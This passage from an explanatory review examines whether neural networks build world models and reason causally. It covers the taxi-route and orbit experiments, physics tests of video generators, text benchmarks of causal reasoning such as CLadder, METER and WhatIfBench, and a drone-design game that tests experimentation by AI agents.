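A classic theorem from the study of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, suggests a better test. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If the states differ, some continuation is legal after one history but not the other, though it may be several steps long. For example, a driver might be able to go north from either of two intersections, but only from one of them could the driver go north and then east. Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from this:

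- *Compression*: take two histories that lead to the same state. Does the network accept the same continuations after both? A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step in it a probability above some threshold, here 1%.
- *Distinction*: take two histories that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's own predictions that are real.

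They applied the measures to transformers they had trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east". One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes after they had randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

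| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | ~100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

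The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and a linear probe could usually decode where the taxi was. But the network usually failed the compression test, because it treated two ways of reaching the same intersection as different. It also handled detours badly. When a random legal turn replaced 10% of its choices, only 8% of its routes remained valid. The network trained on random walks did much better, although it still failed the compression test half of the time.

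Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained many streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much cleaner. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real street map.

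They found similar inconsistencies in general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about how three people are seated. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged the same new statement differently depending on which set it had been given, so its compression score was only 0.21. All the language models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

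### What was inside the taxi network

The conclusion about the random-walk network was wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined its activations and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection a direction in activation space. With these directions they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

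They then edited the taxi's position in the network's activations. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead and 0% without an edit. The network also represents streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

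The same network still makes illegal turns because it sometimes represents the taxi's position incorrectly. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions (about 244 account for most of the variation), so the directions overlap. Normally the signal for the true position is the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. The direction for another intersection can then become the most active, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there.

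Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the correct position to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, but a good part of the failures remained. The compression test also seems to measure something other than what its designers intended. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had placed both histories at the correct shared intersection. Ninety-four of these pairs still failed the test, and the failures arose later, during the long continuations.

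The 2024 diagnosis does hold for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of the intersections in one and 17% in the other, and few of the streets. These networks do have a "compass", a representation of the direction to the destination that the researchers could edit to steer the taxi. A compass and some local rules may be enough to follow ordinary routes, but not to recover from a detour.

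The training data appear to explain most of this difference. In the shortest routes, the destination determines every turn, so the data never include the results of an unhelpful turn. A random walk picks turns without regard to destination, which removes their usual cause much as an intervention would. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them. However, the random datasets were also larger in both cases (91 million random taxi routes against 31 million noisy shortest ones, for example), so these comparisons do not separate the effect of randomness from that of quantity.

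The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on the random walks to predict its own next activations as well as the next turn. This encourages it to summarise the past in a form it can update one move at a time. Compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under heavy detours rose from 85% to 95%. Training a network to predict several turns ahead helped just as much with detours but did not improve compression (0.64). However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a gain in compression from a similar method.

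### What a network extrapolates from

A scientist who understands mechanics can apply it to a new problem after seeing very few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow many. They fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset, and examine how it generalises. They do not decode its activations, as the word "probe" might suggest.

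Suppose that we take 100 unfinished Othello games and label each one 0 or 1. We toss a coin for every board position, so that two games that reached the same board by different moves get the same label. We fine-tune the network on these labels and ask it to label new games. For boards that were not among the examples there is no right answer, but a network that extrapolates from the board should give equal labels to any two games that reach the same board. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that an input $x$ leads to, $D$ for a small dataset and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the prediction after fine-tuning on $D$. Repeating the experiment with many random datasets gives two scores:

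$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

The first score measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second measures whether it treats inputs with different states differently. A network that always output 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores in the results below so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

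When states and outputs are continuous, exact equality is too strict. They then measure how well the prediction for one input forecasts the prediction for another across datasets,

$$\hat{I}(x, x') = -\min_{h} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat{m}_D(x)),\, \hat{m}_D(x')\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared difference and $h$ is a simple function that may translate one prediction into the other. They compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state directly. If the network extrapolates from the state, its values should match the oracle's.

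The main experiment tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explain them. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). Under Newton's laws, a system's state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines how it will move. But when the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

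They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself, and the predictions were poor. To find the law these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple learner given the true state, so neither the data nor the search program caused the failure.

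Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in the training data of general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, together with the force at ten of those times, and asked for the other forces. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but called the force only an "outcome". The problem is solvable because the masses within one solar system are constant, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is always the same number. Most of the predictions were still poor. The models could surely have stated the law, so they lacked the ability to recognise that it applied. But the experiment was small, with five solar systems and models from 2025, and is weak evidence about newer models.

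In simpler worlds the results were mixed. For a walker on a line with five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on respecting states and 0.68 on distinguishing them, while an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, though 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. It was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal next moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks tend to group states by their legal next steps, because that is what their training rewarded.

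However, training clearly taught the Othello network something useful about the board that the two scores do not measure. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 at distinguishing boards, better than the trained one, and did equally well at respecting them. Yet when both learned from a full dataset to tell which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Grouping by legal moves does not rule out an accurate map either. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi network, where it even helped, because if the network confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next turn is still legal.

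*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure with orbits. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. It had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could decode the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe decoded the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force.

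This shows that a transformer can learn something closer to Newton's account, but the evidence comes only from decoding, since Liu and colleagues did not edit the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The decoding result is also less surprising than it looks, because a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous one. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the current and previous ones has therefore nearly computed the force already.

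### Video models and physical laws

Developers hope to use video generators as world models for planning, for instance in robotics. This requires the generated events to obey physical laws, but current models often get the physics wrong even when the images are convincing. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of objects whose motions must stand in a known relation. Two blocks of different mass, for example, should slide down identical slopes in the same time, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. None of the six generators tested, including Google's Veo 3.1, scored above 0.42 out of 1, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 1,280 videos from eight models on 40 tasks, and the best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. All eight scored at least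 93 on showing water settle to the same level in connected vessels, but they averaged only 26.6 on free fall, where the distance should grow with the square of the time. Animations that followed the laws scored about 97.5 on the physical measurements, so the measuring method was not the main cause of the low scores.

Human judges and automated question-answering give similar results. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts found at least one physical error in 83% of generated videos filmed from an outside view and in 94% of those from a first-person view. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) gives Sora 2 and Veo 3, both from 2025, at least 0.95 for showing the right objects but just under 0.7 for physics. All these tests examine only the finished video, so they can't rule out that the generators, like the taxi network, have a good internal model that they fail to use. Ruling this out would require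 looking at their activations.

### Is a partial model still a causal model?

One reply to the negative results is that their standard is too high. A network may have a causal model even if that model covers only part of its world, or only what its task requires.

Calling a representation "causal" can mean that it affects the network's output or that it captures what causes what in the world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the first sense when it describes the Othello edits as confirming the causal role of the board representation. A representation can be causal in the first sense but not the second, because a network could rely heavily on a mere correlation. In Othello, the board representation is causal in both senses, because the board determines which moves are legal. Editing the representation therefore changes the predictions in the same way that changing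 a disc would change the legal moves.

If causal models can be partial, we should ask which interventions a network's model gets right. A network that groups Othello boards by their legal moves can predict the next move, but it will make mistakes about later moves, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones after the next turn. The compass in the shortest-route taxi networks gives the right direction without showing which streets lead there. This fits the theorems about competent agents, which say that an agent that faces few kinds of change needs little causal knowledge. The reply is therefore correct, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to use a network outside its training conditions, where the missing parts matter.

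Liu and colleagues' two orbit networks illustrate this. The one that fits ellipses predicts undisturbed orbits more accurately because it averages over many positions. But if something knocked the planet off course, the 100 past positions this network uses would come from two different ellipses. The network that uses two positions should follow the new orbit almost at once. Liu and colleagues expect an advantage of this kind but did not test it. Neither network would be reliable if the star's mass changed, because every orbit in their training data had the same central mass.

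## How well do language models answer causal questions posed in text?

Most tests of what a large language model knows about causes consist of written questions, because nobody can yet map that knowledge the way researchers have mapped almost everything a small network learned about the streets of Manhattan. The main difficulty is that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have reasoned about the causes, remembered the fact, or picked up a pattern in how the questions are written.

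### Two formal tests

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, turns textbook problems in causal inference into short stories with yes-or-no questions. A program picks a causal graph, some probabilities and a type of question, puts them into words and calculates the answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, give an example in this format. In an imaginary world, a husband affects both his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the clock. The husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. The clock rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. Is it more likely to ring than to stay silent? The answer is yes, because

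$$0.77 \times 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.26 = 0.645$$

This question is about association. An interventional question about the same world would be whether making the husband set the alarm raises the chance that it rings. Nothing in the graph influences the husband, so there is no confounder, and comparing 76% with 26% is enough to answer it. Harder questions require adjusting for a confounder or reasoning about counterfactuals. According to *Causals* (2026), the current version of CLadder has 10,112 questions. They cover all three of Pearl's levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the graph and the numbers. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can carry out a causal calculation, not whether it can find out what causes what.

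Corr2Cause tests whether language models can tell which causal claims follow from correlations. Each of its more than 200,000 examples lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, along with a causal claim for the model to judge. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits those facts. In an example of our own, $A$, $B$ and $C$ all correlate with one another, but $A$ and $C$ are independent once we hold $B$ fixed. These facts fit the chain $A \to B \to C$, but they also fit the reverse chain and a graph in which $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$, so it does not follow that $A$ causes $B$.

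Early models did badly on both tests. GPT-4 got 64% on CLadder, where guessing would give about 50%, according to Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. On Corr2Cause, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, list an F1 score of 29 for GPT-4 and 20 for random guessing. The F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of the claims a model calls valid that really are) with recall $R$ (the share of the valid claims that it finds):

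$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because only about 15% of the claims are valid. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 65% of the time.

Newer models do much better. On CLadder, reasoning models (which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer) now regularly exceed 90%, as Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, report. On Corr2Cause, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar got an F1 score of 66 from OpenAI's o3-mini with a single prompt, and 84 when they split the task into four prompts. The prompts follow a standard method called the PC algorithm:

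1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or when we hold others fixed.
2. Find cases where two unlinked variables are both linked to a third. If they were independent without holding the third fixed, both are causes of it, so draw both arrows towards it.
3. Give the remaining links a direction wherever the other direction would create a loop or contradict step 2.
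4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that is still possible.

Even the single prompt described these steps, so the comparison with GPT-4's score is uneven. The result shows that a model can follow a known method of causal discovery when told which one to use. The result dates from July 2025, and o3-mini is several generations old.

### Recall, patterns and reasoning

One way to prevent models from answering with remembered facts is to ask about invented things. When Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns in CLadder with invented ones, performance stayed essentially the same. Like GPT-4's correct answers about Quabs, this is evidence against the "causal parrots" view that models only recite causal facts.

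However, invented words do not remove patterns in the questions, and Clarke and colleagues found many such patterns in CLadder. For example, one can answer nearly all questions about the average effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the question contains seven probabilities. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, predicted 87% of the answers from surface features after training on other CLadder questions. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open language models that had scored between 52% and 64%. After 16,000 examples, all four exceeded 94%, and the smallest, with 3 billion weights, improved about as fast as one ten times its size.

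Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions. Without these, the questions have no provably correct answer, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from the many copies of it online.

Their results show that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models can't reason causally. An expert who had to answer "yes" or "no" without seeing the graph would probably also compare the two probabilities, and would usually be right. So the small drop doesn't show how models use the graph when they have it. A better test would use questions where the simple comparison gives the wrong answer, as it does in the kidney-stone data.

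Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high CLadder scores do no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar set of formal counterfactual questions. But *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models scored between 77% and 86% on it, much better than chance. These models may have seen CounterBench in training too, because it has been public since early 2025.

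Renaming variables is a similar control for Corr2Cause, since an inference about $A$ and $B$ is equally valid for $X$ and $Y$. A version of GPT-3 trained on the test's examples scored an F1 of 86 on new ones, but renaming the variables reduced its score to 47. Rewording the questions reduced the score of RoBERTa, another trained model, from 95 to 55. These drops show that the older models had learned the wording rather than the logic.

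Lin and colleagues use pairs of factual and counterfactual questions in a method called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. In an example of our own, we first ask the model how many apples there are in three boxes of four, then how many there would be if each box held five. After the model reverses the change, its answer should be 12 again. A model that has memorised a familiar problem but can't work with an altered version may get the first answer right and the third wrong.

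Lin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were right more often than they were consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and took this as a sign of memorisation. On CruxEval, where the model has to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. The researchers also used consistency to filter answers, resampling until the first and third answers matched. This took about four attempts on average and improved most models' accuracy on altered GSM8K problems.

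The measure has two weaknesses. The model writes all three answers together, so it can make them match by copying the first. It can also fail because it reversed its own change incorrectly, which may have little to do with causal understanding. All the models were small open ones with at most about 14 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### Causes in stories

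Outside formal tests, nobody hands the model a causal graph, and it has to work out the causes from ordinary prose. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, tested this with stories in which each event leads to the next. One story begins with its last event:

> The charity fundraiser was made possible because of the successful wine tasting event

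One story mentions a wine tasting and then explains that it resulted from an art exhibition. GPT-4o answered questions about such stories well when they described causes before effects. When the stories reversed this order, it often mistook the event mentioned first for the cause. Human readers recovered the right order in over 98% of a sample of 150 stories, so the stories were clear.

GPT-4o made a second kind of error when a story contradicted common knowledge. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman sleep badly, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. Within the story, the job therefore leads to happiness, but a model that relies on what it knows about stressful jobs will deny this. Yamin and colleagues measured the effect using sentences from real web pages, with the following accuracy:

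| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text agrees with the model's prior knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Text conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first listed all the causal links in the text, and the researchers then derived the answer from its list. This also nearly eliminated the errors caused by reversed order. But when they gave GPT-4o a reversed story along with its own list and asked the question again, the improvement disappeared. GPT-4o could therefore identify the causal links in the text, but it didn't use them when it answered directly. The models in this study date from 2024, so these errors may be much rarer now, but deriving the answer from a list takes little enough work to be worth doing anyway.

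METER, published in April 2026, tests somewhat newer models. It contains 4,145 passages, each with one multiple-choice question for each of Pearl's three levels, adapted to prose. Suppose a clinical report describes how a blocked artery reduced the blood supply to a patient's heart. The first question is what caused the reduced supply, which the text states. The second is what would happen if surgeons reopened the artery, and the third is whether earlier detection would have limited the damage. To prevent models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues gave three models each cause-and-effect pair without the passage, and kept the pair only if all three classified it as having no inherent causal link.

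| | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Humans | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The human figures come from five students who answered a sample of 100 questions. The best models nearly match the students at finding causes in the text, but they are 11 points behind on interventions and 18 on counterfactuals. Model size matters much more at these two levels. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%.

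Each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake, so the models' choices show how they fail. In causal discovery, the most common error was choosing a true but irrelevant fact, at 46% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors. On counterfactual questions, half of its errors were claims the passage didn't support. An experiment on the small model Qwen3-4B suggests a reason for these errors. When Li and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the relevant evidence in the passage to the answer options during the first 24 layers, accuracy on causal discovery fell from 83% to 58%. Accuracy on the other two kinds of question hardly changed, so the model had apparently made little use of the evidence in answering them.

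Some of METER's answers are doubtful. One passage says that Aimery of Cyprus may have taken the title of king around April or May 1196, "because" the Pope already called him king in a letter that December. The question asks why Aimery took the title, and the official answer is the Pope's letter. But the letter, written months later, is a reason for historians to believe that Aimery was king by then, not the cause of his becoming king. A model that rejected the letter as the cause would be marked wrong.

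The counterfactual questions are even more open to dispute. One is about what would have happened if the Pope had called Aimery only "Lord of Cyprus", which the passage doesn't settle. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the official answers to such questions, and human annotators then checked and edited the answers. Still, the students chose the official answer 91% of the time, so bad questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) add in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that METER draws mostly on Wikipedia and news, which may not represent medical records or legal cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so the models of autumn 2026 may not have the same gap.

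### Scenarios that invite a causal mistake

Chang tested for a more specific error, treating an association as the effect of an intervention, which confuses the first two of Pearl's levels. The study used 1,360 scenarios from medicine, economics, history, sport and daily life. Each contains a correlation that suggests a causal claim and a confounder or bias that undermines it. The model has to say whether the claim is justified, and the correct answer is always "no". GPT-3.5 wrongly said "yes" in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7.7%, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%.

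Because the correct answer is always "no", a program that printed "no" every time would get a perfect score, so these figures can't distinguish good causal judgement from a habit of rejecting causal claims. Zhao and colleagues describe studies in which early GPT models inferred causes too often, possibly because people write "therefore" when one event causes another but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models sometimes did not infer a cause even when the text contained enough evidence. Chang attributes Claude's low error rate to systematic doubt about causal claims. Testing whether this doubt is well judged would require scenarios in which the causal claim is correct.

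Some of the remaining errors are also not confusions of levels. Every model failed the same six scenarios, and Chang marks three of them as having disputed answers. The question in a fourth is whether printing money to cover government deficits caused the hyperinflation in Weimar Germany. All the models answered "yes", which is the standard explanation and the answer many economists would give. The official answer is "no", on the grounds that the story comes only from a government that survived the crisis.

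The other two are better examples of a real mistake. In both, a character correctly explains that people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average next time, whatever anyone does. But the scenario also mentions tutoring, which could explain the improvement equally well. The models' answers endorsed the character's statistics without accounting for the tutoring.

When Chang asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?", it corrected about a quarter of its errors. When the prompt named the specific problem, such as selection bias, it corrected 78% of them. So the model could usually apply the relevant concept but had not done so at first, although such a strong hint also reveals that the answer was wrong. The newest models tested are from 2025 and already made few errors, so the test is probably too easy to reveal much about current models.

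### Open "what if" questions

The questions in the tests described so far have fixed answers. WhatIfBench, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, instead has questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", and models must explain what would follow from the imagined change. Most of its 220 questions come from websites where people discuss such scenarios. The questions cover science and technology, history and society, or a mixture of these.

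There is no single correct outcome, so the scoring examines the explanation. GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever it finds that the answer presents one claim as causing another. For each arrow, it then decides whether the answer's text explicitly supports the link. The process score is the fraction of links that pass. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each of $n$ criteria specific to the question, such as whether it covers the important mechanisms and admits uncertainty. With $S_j$ for the rating on criterion $j$,

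$$\text{rubric} = \frac{1}{10n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j \qquad\qquad \text{final} = \frac{\text{process} + \text{rubric}}{2}$$

| | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1% | 46.5% | 52.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1% | 49.9% | 52.0% |

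The process score checks only whether an answer's own text supports a causal link, not whether the link is real, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6% does not measure how often it was right. An answer that clearly stated a false causal claim would get full credit for it. A model can also lose points unfairly, because human reviewers accepted only about 90% of the links that GPT-5.4 had extracted.

The rubric also awards points for content that the question doesn't mention. One question is "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?" A model's answer discussed the likely military and social effects, but got 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it did not say what earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. The model was not given the criteria and was instructed only to answer "carefully and directly". Wang and colleagues don't give scores for human answers, so we can't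 tell how far 64.6% is from what a knowledgeable person would achieve.

Using GPT-5.4 as the only judge could favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company, so Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The ranking stayed the same, and the final scores changed by only 0.6 points on average. The final scores GPT-5.4 gave also correlated well with those given by humans (0.83, compared with 0.94 between two humans). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

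Wang and colleagues also classified the failures in answers that scored below 60. For every model, the most common was a causal gap, where the answer gives a consequence without the steps that would lead to it. Between 49% and 70% of these answers had one. A related failure is naming a change without explaining how it would happen. For example, the answer about women pilots suggested that they might have flown reconnaissance planes and eventually fighters, but did not explain how the armed forces would have recruited them, trained them or assigned them to units.

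Another failure is premise drift, in which an answer goes back to describing the real world. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones might later describe people ordering taxis through an app. GPT-4o's mistake with the stressful job was similar, because it also relied on real-world knowledge over what the prompt said. Premise drift occurred in 14.5% of the weak answers from GPT-5.5, the best model, and in 30% to 39% of those from the other five. However, about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers still had causal gaps. All six models came out before autumn 2026, so newer ones may make these mistakes less often.

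## Can AI agents work out unknown causes by experimenting?

In a written test, the model draws a conclusion from facts it is given. An experimenter also has to decide what to try. With the two lights that are always both on or both off, turning $X$ on by hand shows whether $X$ controls $Y$. If it doesn't, more trials with $X$ won't show whether $Y$ controls $X$ or a hidden timer controls both, but setting $Y$ will. A good experimenter therefore keeps track of which explanations are still possible and picks an intervention for which they predict different results.

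### A game with misleading records

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with a game in which the agent designs a drone by choosing how much armour to put on each of seven parts, such as the engine, the wing and the antenna. A hidden SCM determines how weather, enemies and damage affect the drone's survival. In most scenarios, the agent starts with records of earlier flights. It can then send out 200 test drones in up to ten batches, and after each batch it learns how many survived and something about the conditions. Finally, it submits one design, which is flown on 1,000 drones, and a short report explaining its choice. The agent wins if at least 75% of this fleet survives, except in one of the 14 scenarios, where the threshold is 55%.

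Six scenarios are variants of the "antenna trap". If $x$ is the antenna's armour and $d$ is the damage the weather would do to an unprotected antenna, the antenna's remaining health is

$$H = \max\big(0,\; 50 - d + \min(3.5x,\; 0.8d)\big)$$

A working antenna emits signals that enemies can detect. While it works, the chance of detection is a base rate plus $0.75 \times H/50$. If it dies, the chance falls to 30% of the base rate. If a storm does 60 points of damage, an antenna without armour dies, which makes the drone hard to detect. With 10 units of armour, $H$ is 25, which adds 37.5 percentage points to the chance of detection. With 20 units, $H$ is 38, which adds 57 points. The best design therefore has no antenna armour, and about 82% of drones with that design survive.

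The records don't show this because they include only drones that came back. This is selection bias, which arises when whether a case enters the data depends on the things being studied. In our own example, the records list 125 survivors, 85 with broken antennas and 40 with working ones. If 100 drones of each kind set out, 85% of those with broken antennas survived but only 40% of the others, so a broken antenna helped a great deal. If instead 170 drones had broken antennas and 80 had working ones, half of each group survived and the antenna made no difference. The records are the same in both cases. An agent that treats the many broken antennas as a weakness will add armour, which makes things worse.

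MBZUAI, the university that led the project, compares this to a Second World War problem in its article *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026). Analysts wanted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not returned.

Test flights solve the problem because the agent knows how many drones it sent. In one run shown by Chen and colleagues, the agent suspected the records and first flew the default design again. Every drone in the records had survived, but only 40% of the new batch did. The agent then tried an antenna without armour, and 85% of that batch survived. In the final fleet, 926 of 1,000 drones survived. In another run, on a variant of the same scenario, the agent assumed that antenna armour was protective and never tested less than 20 units. It settled on 40 units after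 a batch with 60% survival, and only 344 of its 1,000 drones survived.

Experimenting does not help if the agent explains away the results. In a third run, MiMo-V2-Flash started from records of a nearly optimal design with 5 units of antenna armour. It raised the armour to 15 units, and only 45% of the test batch survived. It then reasoned that the other parts might need more armour too.

Seven more scenarios have a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference destroys drones and is strongest where they fly low, so low altitude looks dangerous and an agent may waste effort on a better engine. The solution is a shield and a signal filter. MBZUAI traces the idea to William Farr, who found in the 1850s that fewer people died of cholera in the higher parts of London. He concluded that altitude protected them, but contaminated water lower down was causing the deaths.

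### How the agents did

Chen and colleagues ran 30 models three times on each scenario. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved an average survival rate of 68.0%, whereas the optimal designs achieve between 78% and 85%. For comparison, choosing armour at random gave 52.0%. The overall average conceals large differences between scenarios, which become visible if we group the published scores:

| | Antenna (6 scenarios) | Interference (6) | Conditions change before the final flight (2) | All 14 |
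|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 70% | 29% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 81% | 68% | 28% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76% | 71% | 33% | 68% |
| Average of 30 models | 72% | 63% | 29% | 62% |

In the antenna scenarios, the best models exceeded the winning threshold on average and came close to the published optimum of about 82%. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on one variant, so scores above that optimum are possible. The two scenarios in the fourth column lower the overall scores considerably. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5 would have averaged 74%.

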